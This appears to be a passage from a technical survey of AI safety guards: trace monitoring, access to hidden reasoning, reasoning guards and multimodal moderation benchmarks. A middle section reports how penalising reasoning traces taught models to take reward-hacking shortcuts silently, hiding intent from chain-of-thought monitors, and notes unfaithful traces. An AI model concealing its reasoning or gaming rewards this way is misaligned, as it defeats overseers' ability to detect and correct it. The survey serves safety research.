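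The training labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream partly address this. For each point in an output already labelled unsafe or controversial, several language models wrote continuations, and the finished-text guard classified the results. The point was a candidate for where the harm starts if at least 85% of the completed texts were classified as unsafe or controversial. A large Qwen model then classified the text up to that point without predicting what would follow, and the point counted only if this model also found the text unsafe or controversial. If continuations often end up safe after a hiding place is mentioned, the mention can keep its safe label.

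However, the continuations came from a mixture of models, and the operator's own model may return to safe output more often than those models do. Every token after the starting point was also labeled unsafe, including any later refusal. The guard therefore learned to keep classifying an output as unsafe after a refusal, which is close to ReasoningShield's rule.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) proposes training a guard to forecast how risky the continuation will be, instead of detecting where harm starts. This seems well suited to traces, because a harmful idea in a trace would get a low forecast if the model usually goes on to reject it. However, the published comparison covers only prompts and answers.

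Stopping the output also prevents the operator from seeing whether the flag was right. An operator can estimate how often flags are wrong by letting a random sample of flagged traces run to the end, hidden from the user, and counting how many finish with a refusal and a safe answer.

### Who can read the raw trace

All of this requires access to the trace, and the companies with the best-known hosted models mostly withhold it.

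| Models | What an outside operator normally receives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted | A summary on request, plus an encrypted copy |
| Anthropic | A summary or no text, plus an encrypted copy |
| Google Gemini (as of 2025) | A summary |
| Open-weight models | The full trace |

Developers using OpenAI's hosted models can request a summary of the reasoning but not the raw text, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. OpenAI can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer sends back with later messages.

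Anthropic states in its developer documentation that it returns a summary of the model's reasoning, "never the raw chain of thought," and that developers can turn the summary off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), so Li and colleagues could test guards on its traces. Most outsiders who repeated the test on a newer Claude would be scoring summaries, because getting the full text requires an enterprise agreement, according to McCanna in *the text in claude codes extended thinking*.

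Google had also disabled raw thoughts in its developer interface by 2025. A reply in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, called the demand for them reasonable, so the policy may have changed since.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, can read all the text it generates as well as its internal states.

With a hosted model, an outside guard can check the prompt, the summary of the reasoning trace, the answer and any actions the model takes. Checking the summary protects the user from harmful content in it, but doesn't establish that the trace was safe, because the summary can leave out the detail that makes the trace harmful. A guard trained on raw traces may also do worse on summaries, which are shorter and probably lack a trace's hesitations and reversals.

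The operator also can't inspect the encrypted copy, which carries the model's reasoning into later turns. For some accounts and models, Anthropic returns an error if the operator has changed anything before an encrypted block, even to remove harmful text. The operator can avoid the error by dropping the block, but the model then loses that reasoning.

### What standard should apply to a hidden trace?

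One view is that a hidden trace is still output and should meet the same standard as an answer. The trace can shape the answer, and it may not stay hidden. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saves the model's thinking blocks in log files on the user's computer. McCanna found that the saved blocks contained an encrypted signature but no text. If an operator kept similar logs for an open-weight model, any harmful instructions in the traces would be readable.

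The opposing view is that the trace is working material and should be held to a lighter standard, so that the model can think through a dangerous request before refusing it. Candid traces also help people oversee the model. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI used GPT-4o to check whether a stronger model, o3-mini, was cheating on programming tasks. Reading the trace could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. That advantage would disappear if the model stopped writing down what it was doing.

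The two views conflict less if a flag doesn't have to mean a block. A flag on a hidden trace can trigger a stricter check of the answer and an entry in a restricted log. The operator can reserve an immediate stop for material that would be dangerous even in a log, such as complete instructions for a weapon. This works only if the answer check is good, because a weak one would let through harm that the trace had already revealed. The case for a lighter standard is much weaker when users can see the trace.

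### When a guard's verdict becomes a training penalty

A developer who has a guard that reads traces may want to use its verdicts as a reward for training the model. The Qwen team did this with Qwen3Guard and a small Qwen model. The first version of the reward was 1 if the guard judged both the trace and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. In reasoning mode, training with this reward raised the share of responses that a separate judge rated safe from 43.8% to 99.7%, but it also raised the refusal rate from 6.5% to 95.2%.

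Both versions penalised unsafe traces, and the second also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. The second version reached 83.4% safe responses with a refusal rate of 6.2%, but the score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 55.9 to 51.2. The team measured safety, refusals and general ability, but these measures would not show whether the model still relied on harmful ideas without writing them down.

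The incentive to do so is simple. Suppose an honest solution to a task earns a reward of *H*, a forbidden shortcut earns *S*, and the guard subtracts *λ* whenever the trace mentions the shortcut:

- honest solution: *H*
- shortcut, discussed in the trace: *S* − *λ*
- shortcut, not mentioned: *S*

Any positive *λ* makes taking the shortcut silently more rewarding than taking it openly. If *S* is greater than *H*, no penalty on the trace makes honesty the best choice. The penalty works as intended only if the model can't take the shortcut without writing about it. In OpenAI's test, adding the trace monitor to the reward improved behaviour under light training, but with more training the model learned to hide its intent.

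In October 2026, Google reported a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The following details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Over the run, the language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

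If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 were silent, there would have been 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent. Silent shortcuts would have about quadrupled while the traces looked much cleaner. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible to the grading process, the amount of shortcut-related language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

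The same incentive applies when a guard checks for harmful content rather than reward hacking. *S* is then the reward for an answer that draws on a harmful idea, and *λ* is the penalty for spelling the idea out. Developers can reduce the risk by calculating penalties from answers and actions alone and using the guard's verdicts on traces only for evaluation.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these accidents make it harder to tell whether later bad behaviour was intentional. Models trained on the reasoning of an affected model could also inherit the habit of concealment. The post also acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report relies little on readable traces.

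### Correcting a trace instead of stopping it

An operator who can intervene in the model's output can have the model revise flagged text instead of blocking it. The Qwen team combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with an existing method called CARE, which holds recent text in a 40-token buffer. When the guard flags something, the system deletes back to an earlier point and prompts the model to reconsider, up to five times. In reasoning mode, this raised the share of safe responses from 43.8% to 72.0%, and a judge model's quality score from 58.1 to 67.8. Users waited for an average of 101 additional tokens. The method involves no training, so it doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning.

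*REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's internal state instead of its text. The researchers first collected 170 pairs of outputs, each with a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. For each group, safe and unsafe, they averaged the internal states at the third token of the trace, and they used the difference between the two averages as a starting direction. They then refined the direction so that adding it made safe continuations more likely and unsafe ones less likely.

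In use, the model writes the opening of its trace normally. At the third token, a simple classifier called a gate reads the internal state *h* and outputs *g* = 1 for an apparently harmful request or 0 for any other. The system replaces *h* with

*h* + *g* × *α* × *δ*,

where *δ* is the learned direction and *α* sets its strength. The model then writes the rest of the trace and the answer without further changes.

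The table shows results for the largest of the three models tested, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The harmful requests come from a set of 273, and the ordinary ones from a set of 500 instructions.

| Method | Trace and answer both safe, harmful requests | Refusals, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.06% | 5.33% |
| Edit at the end of the prompt, with a gate | 71.31% | 5.47% |
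| Edit at the third token, no gate | 82.05% | 10.67% |
| REACT | 82.05% | 5.40% |

The gate prevents nearly all the additional refusals. But the ordinary instructions are easy to tell apart from harmful requests, and refusals would probably rise more on harmless questions about sensitive subjects. The true share of safe outputs may also be lower than 82%, because a version of Llama Guard classified the outputs, and the Llama Guards miss many unsafe traces.

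About 98% of REACT's improvement came from a change in the very next token. Editing the internal state without changing that token gave almost none of the benefit. REACT therefore works mainly by changing the trace's opening, which influences everything after it. The same edit had much less effect at the seventh to ninth tokens than at the second to sixth. A classifier's risk predictions kept improving up to the fifth token, but the effect of the edit peaked earlier, so the best point to correct a problem may come before the best point to detect it.

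REACT's gate runs after the model has written only two tokens, so it acts more like a prompt guard than a trace guard. It can't respond to a trace that starts safely and turns harmful a thousand tokens later, whereas CARE can because its guard keeps checking the trace. REACT also requires access to the model's internals, so only the developers of a hosted model can use it on that model.

### Traces that leave out what drives the answer

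Even a fully visible trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by giving models questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

How much an unfaithful trace matters depends on what the guard is for. Weapon instructions in a trace are harmful if someone reads them, whether or not they influenced the answer, so a content guard can still flag them. An unfaithful trace is a bigger problem when the operator treats a clean trace as evidence of a safe answer. The model could omit the harmful consideration from the trace, and even a perfect text classifier would have nothing to detect. The answer should therefore be checked separately, even when the trace is clean.

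Some models can also control what they write in a trace. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very high on a benchmark of this ability, created after Google released the model. A high score makes a clean trace less reassuring, though it doesn't show that a model hides anything in normal use.

Future traces may contain less of the model's reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a technique that allows it to work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. A text guard can't check computation that isn't written out as text. Activation probes might detect some of it, but only the developer can run them on a hosted model.

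## Whether a guard should reason before it judges

A reasoning trace comes from the model that a guard protects, but the guard can also write its own reasoning before it gives a verdict, whatever content it is checking. Developers usually call this reasoning a rationale. Given the question about hiding mace from airport security, an ordinary guard immediately outputs "unsafe". A reasoning guard first writes that the user wants to get a banned item past a checkpoint, then identifies the rule that this breaks, and then outputs "unsafe".

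### How a guard learns to write rationales

Moderation datasets contain labels but no rationales, so developers have a stronger model write the rationales. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples with their correct labels and asked for the steps that lead to those labels. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write such steps and then label whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused.

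The next stage of training focuses on hard examples. The guard judges each example several times, and the examples that receive both right and wrong verdicts form a new training set. The guard learns to prefer outputs with the right verdict over those with the wrong one, and examples it usually gets wrong count for more. Training the largest model to imitate GPT-4o brought its average F1 to 83.3, and the preference stage added 0.7 points.

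GuardReasoner-Omni, the 2026 successor, instead uses reinforcement learning on hard examples. Zhu and colleagues reward short rationales only when the verdict is correct. This encourages brevity on easy cases without rewarding the guard for stopping early on cases it gets wrong.

Reinforcement learning has had mixed results elsewhere. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that without reinforcement learning, rationales could distract the guard from the right verdict, and that reinforcement learning improved accuracy mainly when the guard explained before judging. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tried it on hard examples and found that it helped on some tasks but lowered the overall score.

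### What rationales are good for

A rationale gives a human reviewer something to check. Liu and colleagues took cases in which their guard, GuardReasoner, disagreed with the benchmark's label and had three annotators relabel them with the guard's explanation in view. With the corrected labels, the largest GuardReasoner model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.5 to 69.4. The explanations probably exposed some wrong labels, but the procedure favours GuardReasoner because the annotators reconsidered only labels that differed from its own and saw its explanations when they did.

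The evidence for reasoning is stronger on custom policies. Sreedhar and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data, with and without rationales from DeepSeek-R1. One of their tests, CoSA, uses policies that can contradict what a guard learned in training. For example, a policy might allow slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. Rationales raised F1 on CoSA from 81.8 to 88.2, but on standard benchmarks only from 83.2 to 84.1.

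Training on labels alone helped with some custom policies but not others. On DynaGuard, a test whose policies overlap with the training policy, it raised Llama's F1 from 74.6 to 87.1, and rationales added only another half point. On CoSA, Llama already scored 82.2 without guard training, so labels alone brought no gain. Labels may have taught the guard to apply one policy by habit, which a rationale can override by making the guard work through the operator's rule. More varied training data also helped. Adding conversations with rules about permitted topics raised a reasoning guard's CoSA score from 86.2 to 90.9.

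### LeanGuard and the missing baseline

Most comparisons of reasoning guards with ordinary ones use guards that also differ in model, size or training data. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) varied only whether the guard was trained to write rationales. It trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on GuardReasoner's dataset, three times to write the rationale and the labels and three times to write the labels alone. The table compares its result with earlier tests that also kept the base model fixed.

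| Base model and test | F1 without rationales | F1 with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, standard benchmarks (GuardReasoner) | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| Llama 8B, standard benchmarks (GuardReasoner) | 67.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 1B, standard benchmarks (Na) | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Llama 8B, standard benchmarks (Sreedhar and colleagues) | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Llama 8B, CoSA policies (Sreedhar and colleagues) | 81.8 | 88.2 |

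GuardReasoner's large gains seem to come mostly from a weak baseline. Its label-only 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1-billion-parameter one, a sign that something went wrong in training. The larger model scored 56.6 on detecting refusals, but 87.7 when Liu and colleagues trained it on just one of the four datasets. Na's label-only model reached 81.4 on essentially the same data.

Na's comparison also has limits. Each model trained on the data only once, and models may need longer to learn to write a good rationale than a label. The released GuardReasoner 1B, which had more training, scored 82.1 in his tests. He extends his conclusion to 3-billion-parameter models, but at that size he compares his guard only with the released GuardReasoner, so he no longer holds the base model constant.

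His own guard, LeanGuard, goes further and generates no text. It builds on ModernBERT, a 395-million-parameter model that processes the input in both directions and turns it into one vector. Three small classifiers predict the three labels from that vector. LeanGuard averaged 82.9 with roughly a hundredth of the reasoning guard's computation. This result shows that a small classifier is good enough for these benchmarks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because ModernBERT is also newer than Llama.

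### Can a rationale help if it adds no information?

Na also offers a theoretical argument. Let *X* be the input, *Y* its correct label and *R* the rationale. The guard writes *R* from *X* alone, apart from random sampling, so for anyone who already has *X*, *R* contains no further evidence about *Y*:

I(*Y*; *R* | *X*) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

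The equation is correct, but it applies equally to long division. The numbers 8,633 and 89 determine the quotient, 97, so the written working adds no information, yet most people need it to get the answer. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing a rationale lets it do more computation before it gives a verdict. Na accepts this and turns to measurement.

Na had the reasoning guard write several rationales for each input, and the majority verdict changed on only 5.1% of inputs. He also trained a probe on the guard's internal states at the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the rationale. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the rationale and at the end. Na concludes that the verdict is usually fixed before the guard writes its rationale, and that the rationale justifies the verdict afterwards.

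Neither measurement settles whether a rationale can change the verdict. A guard may reach the same verdict every time and still need the reasoning, just as someone who does a long division correctly five times needs the working each time. An average can also stay stable while individual cases move in opposite directions. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) stopped rationales after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, that probability was 9% at the start and 99% at the end, so a rationale can change a verdict, in this case for the worse.

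A more direct test is to run the same guard on the same input with and without a rationale. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard whose training includes this comparison, which shows whether a rationale corrected a mistake, introduced one, or made no difference. The guard also learns when to reason. Its training penalizes skipping a rationale on a hard policy more than writing an unnecessary one on an easy policy.

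### ResponseGuard on images and live answers

Na's follow-up, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, takes the question to image-text inputs. Its guard, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and turns the request, the answer and any image into one vector *h*. It compares *h* with two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content. For each group, it computes

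*z* = log(average of exp(cos(*h*, *r*) / 0.2)),

where *r* runs over the group's references and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The probability of harm is 1 / (1 + exp(*z*safe − *z*harm)). If the cosine is 0.6 with every harmful reference and 0.2 with every safe one, the two scores are 3 and 1, and the probability is 88%.

The table compares it with the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL, which writes rationales. Both guards trained on the same examples, but ResponseGuard used only the labels.

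| | ResponseGuard 2B | GuardReasoner-VL 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, average F1 | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Prompts, average F1 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Text prompts only | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Harmful-image set | 65.5 | 70.9 |
| Time per verdict | 0.068 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

The comparison shows that a guard can match a larger reasoning guard on answers without generating any text. It isn't a controlled test of reasoning, because the lead on answers is less than a point and the two guards build on different models. On prompts, the reasoning guard is ahead, mostly because of images.

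Na suspects that the image gap comes from the image encoders, which neither guard's developers adapted. But a weakness that both guards share doesn't explain why one does better than the other. He also found that GuardReasoner-VL directs only 6% of its attention to the image when it gives its verdict. This could happen if the rationale had already put the relevant details into words, so it is weak evidence that the guard ignores images. New rationales changed 7.8% of its verdicts on images and 2.5% on text, which suggests that rationales matter somewhat more for images.

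ResponseGuard is fast enough to rerun after every sentence of an answer. Used this way, it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. A product would need a much higher threshold for stopping an answer, which would let more harmful text through.

### Rationales and strict thresholds

Many operators need a very low false positive rate because most of their traffic is harmless. To compare guards at such a rate, researchers raise each guard's threshold until it flags at most 1% of safe items, then measure its recall. LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning guard's was 10.1%. If 1% of inputs were harmful, about 31% of LeanGuard's flags would be correct, compared with 9% for the reasoning guard.

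Chegini and colleagues found much the same with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose recall fell from 40.0% without rationales to 13.8% with them. Average accuracy was higher with rationales, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy or F1 would not show this drop.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. After writing an argument for a verdict, the guard gives that verdict a probability close to 100%, even when the verdict is wrong. In Na's follow-up, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were practically zero or one, so raising the threshold can't separate mistaken flags from correct ones.

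Averaging the scores from runs with and without a rationale may help. Chegini and colleagues tested this on a related task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. On one dataset, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without rationales, 70.6% with them and 79.2% with the averaged scores. Rationales alone helped here because the model already made few false positives on that dataset.

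### When the rationale contradicts the verdict

A rationale is useful for an audit only if the verdict follows from it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, describe two ways the verdict can contradict the rationale. In *under-enforcement*, the rationale identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe". In *over-enforcement*, the rationale describes the content as acceptable but the verdict is "unsafe". A guard trained in the usual way to imitate rationales made both errors.

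To reduce them, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write rationales from the policy, the input and the correct label. An evaluator model scored each rationale out of 10 for how well it applied the policy and how well it supported the verdict, and the researchers kept only the high-scoring ones. They also identified the attention heads most involved in writing the rationale and those most involved in choosing the verdict, then trained the guard to keep the activity of the two groups close to the pattern in consistent examples.

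The 7-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 81.6 on prompts and 81.7 on responses, less than a point above GuardReasoner 8B on each. The attention step raised the consistency score on prompts from 9.11 to 9.39. This gain is hard to interpret because the same untrained model scores 8.02 in one of the researchers' comparisons and 8.39 in another.

Consistency also differs from accuracy, because a guard that misreads a request can write a rationale that fits its wrong verdict. A version trained with preference optimisation scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency, 9.65 against 9.36, but had a lower F1.

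Even a consistent rationale may not be the reason for the verdict. GuardReasoner, ConsisGuard and the guard of Sreedhar and colleagues all learned from rationales that a teacher wrote to justify a correct label it already knew. *RePolicy* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, states that its training rewards do not independently check the rationale. A reviewer should therefore treat a rationale as an argument to check against the content and the policy.

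### Explanations without the delay

The delay a rationale adds depends on how one measures it. Na's follow-up reports a 150-fold difference for single requests. GuardReasoner 8B took only 2.6 times as long per query as its label-only counterpart (35.8 milliseconds against 13.9), although it wrote 260 tokens instead of 17. The GuardReasoner test ran on software designed to process many requests efficiently, so its times mostly reflect the cost to the operator, and a user still has to wait for the whole rationale.

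Sreedhar and colleagues cut rationales from about 15 sentences to one, which reduced the added processing time from 171% to 35%. F1 on standard benchmarks stayed at 84.1, but on CoSA it fell from 88.2 to 83.7.

They also trained one guard with a switch for turning rationales on or off. On standard benchmarks, it scored 84.7 with the switch off and 84.6 with it on, both above the 83.2 of the guard trained only on labels. Training on rationales can thus improve a guard even if it never writes them in use. *DT-Guard* (2026) applies this idea to a 4-billion-parameter guard that outputs only labels and outperforms several guards twice its size.

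Other developers keep the extra computation but don't have the guard write out its reasoning. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes training that compresses written rationales into a series of internal states. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a guard that feeds each internal state back in as its next input and has a separate decoder that writes an explanation when an auditor asks for one. A similar guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) beat the model it learned from, which does write out its reasoning, in six of nine comparisons.

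The simplest option is to give the verdict first and explain only flagged inputs, as YuFeng-XGuard can. If a guard flags 5% of inputs and each explanation takes 240 tokens, explanations add an average of 12 tokens per input. An explanation written after the verdict can't improve that verdict, but a reviewer still gets an explanation for every blocked message.

### Where reasoning has been shown to pay

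For short text under a familiar policy, a label-only guard is the better default, because rationales add about one point of F1 at most in the better-controlled tests and can sharply reduce recall at strict thresholds. Rationales help most clearly when the policy differs from the training policy. Sreedhar and colleagues found the same pattern with a smaller Gemma model, though SingGuard gained only two points from full reasoning on its changed rules.

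Step-by-step instructions also helped a general model judge reasoning traces in Li and colleagues' test. Results for image-text pairs are mixed. Describing each part first helped weaker models on MuPHI but did little on real memes, and Nemotron's reasoning mode did not consistently raise its F1.

Very long inputs remain the largest gap. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner 1B while reading at most 512 tokens, so these benchmarks rarely require a guard to search a long text. In LongGuard, GuardReasoner lost about half its recall. Chen and colleagues measured a fall from 77% to 15% for a reasoning guard from NVIDIA, while gpt-oss-safeguard declined much less. These guards differ in size and training, so the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

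A rationale might help on a long document if the guard used it to quote suspicious passages before judging them. But if the guard's attention misses the harmful paragraph, the rationale will cover only the harmless ones. Testing the same guard on LongGuard with reasoning turned on and then off would show which effect is stronger.

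## Several images, audio and video, and reasoning about images

Photographs of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down are each harmless alone, but in sequence they suggest an overdose. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* uses this example to introduce harm that arises only across several images. Checking each image separately fails for the same reason that checking a picture and its caption separately does. Checking every combination isn't practical either, because an album of 20 images contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The guard has to read the whole sequence at once. Some guards, such as Nemotron 3.5, can't do this because they accept only one image.

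### Harmless images that form a harmful sequence

The researchers built 1,434 harmful sequences in seven categories, including self-harm, violence, and fraud. For most of them, a language model wrote a harmful scene and split it into clues, and an image model drew each clue as a separate harmless picture. Three large models checked the labels, but the models often disagreed, so two human annotators also reviewed each sequence. The researchers included an equal number of harmless sequences to test whether a model mistakes ordinary pictures for harmful ones. The test set has 287 sequences of each kind.

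| Model | Harmful sequences caught | Harmless sequences cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 5.6% | 99.3% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 16.4% | 96.5% |
| Tencent moderation service | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.2% |
| MiShield 8B | 92.0% | 90.2% |

The moderation services take one image at a time, so the researchers joined each sequence into a single picture for them. This format explains some of the misses, and it also lowered GPT-5.4's recall to 58.5% and MiShield's to 70.0%. But GPT-5.4 still caught more than three times as many harmful sequences as OpenAI's moderation service from the same pictures.

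Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest recall but cleared only two thirds of the harmless sequences. Its reported precision of 85% implies that it flagged about 16% of the harmless sequences, so it probably gave no usable verdict on the remaining 17% or so.

MiShield, the researchers' own guard, is a version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained on 2,294 sequences. It writes three sentences before its verdict, covering which objects matter, how they relate across the images, and what the whole sequence implies. Training doubled the model's recall but raised its false positive rate from about 4% to 10%. MiShield still flags some harmless sequences and misses some harmful ones. For example, it linked a meat market and some anatomical models to a trade in human organs, and it interpreted pills and a digital scale as someone packing sweets.

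It is less clear how far this skill transfers. MiShield's accuracy was 86.7% on harm categories held out of training, compared with 91.1% on the main test. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% on both, so MiShield's lead shrank from six points to two. On two sets of single images, MiShield did about as well as the best large models. That comparison leaves out the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B, so it doesn't show whether training helped or hurt on single images.

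The held-out categories also come from the same production process, and the researchers acknowledge that their sequences may not resemble real social media posts. Real albums would probably be harder to moderate, because each picture in the generated sequences carries a clue, while a holiday album might have three relevant pictures among forty others.

### One classifier for text, images, sound and video

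A guard that checks video frame by frame can miss harm that depends on the order of events, and one that checks only a transcript misses tone of voice and background noise. Two recent guards avoid both problems by building on models that convert every kind of input into vectors, which a single language model processes together.

In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such a guard on more than 210,000 examples, for which larger models had written explanations of the known labels. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner-Omni in a similar way on 181,000 examples, then applied reinforcement learning. Rewarding brevity cut the 3-billion-parameter version's average output from 281 tokens to 177 without lowering its F1.

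The table compares the 3-billion-parameter versions on datasets with scores for both. GuardReasoner-Omni's text and image results come from *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Input | OmniGuard, F1 | GuardReasoner-Omni, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Text | 82.2 | 86.8 |
| ToxicChat | Text | 67.0 | 79.5 |
| UnsafeBench | Image | 72.3 | 81.8 |
| VLGuard | Image | 79.3 | 71.9 |
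| LlavaGuard | Image | 73.9 | 68.5 |
| SafeSora | Video | 70.1 | 57.7 |
| MuTox | Speech | 41.8 | 42.2 |

Neither guard scores higher on every dataset, and differences in how the teams prepared the data may explain some of the gaps in scores. GuardReasoner-Omni's training data also draws on all seven datasets, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar sources.

Both guards do badly on MuTox, a set of speech recordings, but OmniGuard scored 88.4 on a test that uses WildGuard's text items read aloud by a speech synthesiser. OmniGuard apparently handles clearly spoken text much like written text and has trouble with real recordings, although MuTox's definition of toxicity may also differ.

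Judging a video clip as a whole seems to help. The 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-Omni averaged an F1 of 81.2 on five video sets. GuardReasoner-VL averaged 69.0 when it judged 16 frames from each clip separately and flagged the clip if any frame was unsafe. Training data probably accounts for some of this difference, because only GuardReasoner-Omni had trained on video. Policy matters for video too. The general model Qwen3-Omni scored almost zero on two sets of footage showing crimes and violence, perhaps because the footage, like a photograph of a rifle, contains no request.

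Training a guard to recognize harm in one medium also helps it recognize harm in others. Zhu, Wen and colleagues left each medium out of training in turn, and F1 on the omitted medium fell by at most 3.4 points. Judging inputs that combine media is a different skill, and OmniGuard was weak at it in Omni-UBench. Its developers tested it on combined inputs but reported only accuracy, as they did for test sets made up entirely of unsafe items, so those results don't show how often it flagged safe inputs.

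### Harm composed across media and harm diluted by them

Some video generators now accept text, pictures, sound and video clips together as instructions for a new clip. Jiang and colleagues built 11,024 harmful requests of this kind, covering all 11 combinations of two or more media. They had reviewers judge each part alone as well as the whole request, which allowed them to sort the requests by how many parts are harmful on their own:

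- **Composed harm:** no part is harmful alone (1,450 requests).
- **Diluted harm:** some parts are harmful and the rest are not (7,224).
- **Full harm:** every part is harmful (2,350).

The table shows unsafe recall for eight existing guards and for PerceptGuard, which the team built. The second column of percentages excludes requests that a guard could not read, such as audio and video for a text guard. The last column covers 725 composed requests that split one event into ordered pieces, and counts unreadable requests as misses.

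| Guard | Reads | All requests | Requests it could read at least partly | Composed, in ordered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Text | 35.5% | 58.5% | 22.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Text | 32.1% | 52.8% | 32.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Text, images | 33.9% | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| Shieldstral 3B | Text, images | 40.1% | 45.4% | 19.6% |
| SingGuard 4B | Text, images | 59.6% | 67.5% | 36.0% |
| SafeWatch 8B | Text, video | 9.7% | 19.5% | 12.4% |
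| Qwen3-Omni 30B | All four | 61.3% | 61.3% | 48.8% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | All four | 71.5% | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| PerceptGuard 3B | All four | 86.1% | 86.1% | 91.7% |

Access to every medium helps, but the two existing guards with that access still missed about half of these composed requests. Correct flags may also overstate how well guards connect the parts. Only 400 of the 725 requests contain text, and YuFeng-XGuard flagged 236 of those 400 based on text that reviewers had judged harmless by itself, so either the text hinted at the harm or the guard was right by accident.

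To measure dilution, Jiang and colleagues took 100 requests that each had one harmful part and added harmless parts in other media, leaving the harmful part unchanged.

| Guard | One harmless part | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 79% | 70% | 60% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 73% | 59% | 56% |
| PerceptGuard 3B | 76% | 89% | 79% |

Both existing guards lost 17 to 19 points after the addition of only two more files. Harmless filler produces the same pattern in long text. As in text, each addition also makes the input longer, so the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of dilution.

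High recall can again come from flagging too much. SingGuard caught 96% of harmful requests that combined text and an image, and Nemotron caught 62%. Qwen3Guard caught 66% from the text alone, which suggests that the text often revealed the harm. Jiang and colleagues also tested the guards on 428 harmless image-text pairs in which the image or the text looks dangerous by itself. SingGuard flagged 68% of these and Nemotron 78%. PerceptGuard had the lowest rate of the six guards, at 43%.

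### How PerceptGuard links the parts to the whole

During training, PerceptGuard scores the risk of each part and of the whole request between 0 and 1. Let *r* be the score of the whole and *m* the highest score of any part. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, training penalises the model when it breaks one of three rules:

- For composed harm, *r* should be at least *m* + 0.2.
- For diluted harm with one harmful part, *r* should be no more than 0.05 below that part's score.
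- For a harmless request made of harmless parts, *r* should be at most *m* + 0.05.

If two harmless parts score 0.10 and 0.15, the whole should score at least 0.35 when the combination is harmful and at most 0.20 when it isn't. These rules only push the scores apart. Since 0.35 is still below the flagging threshold of 0.5, the label penalty has to raise the harmful combination's score the rest of the way.

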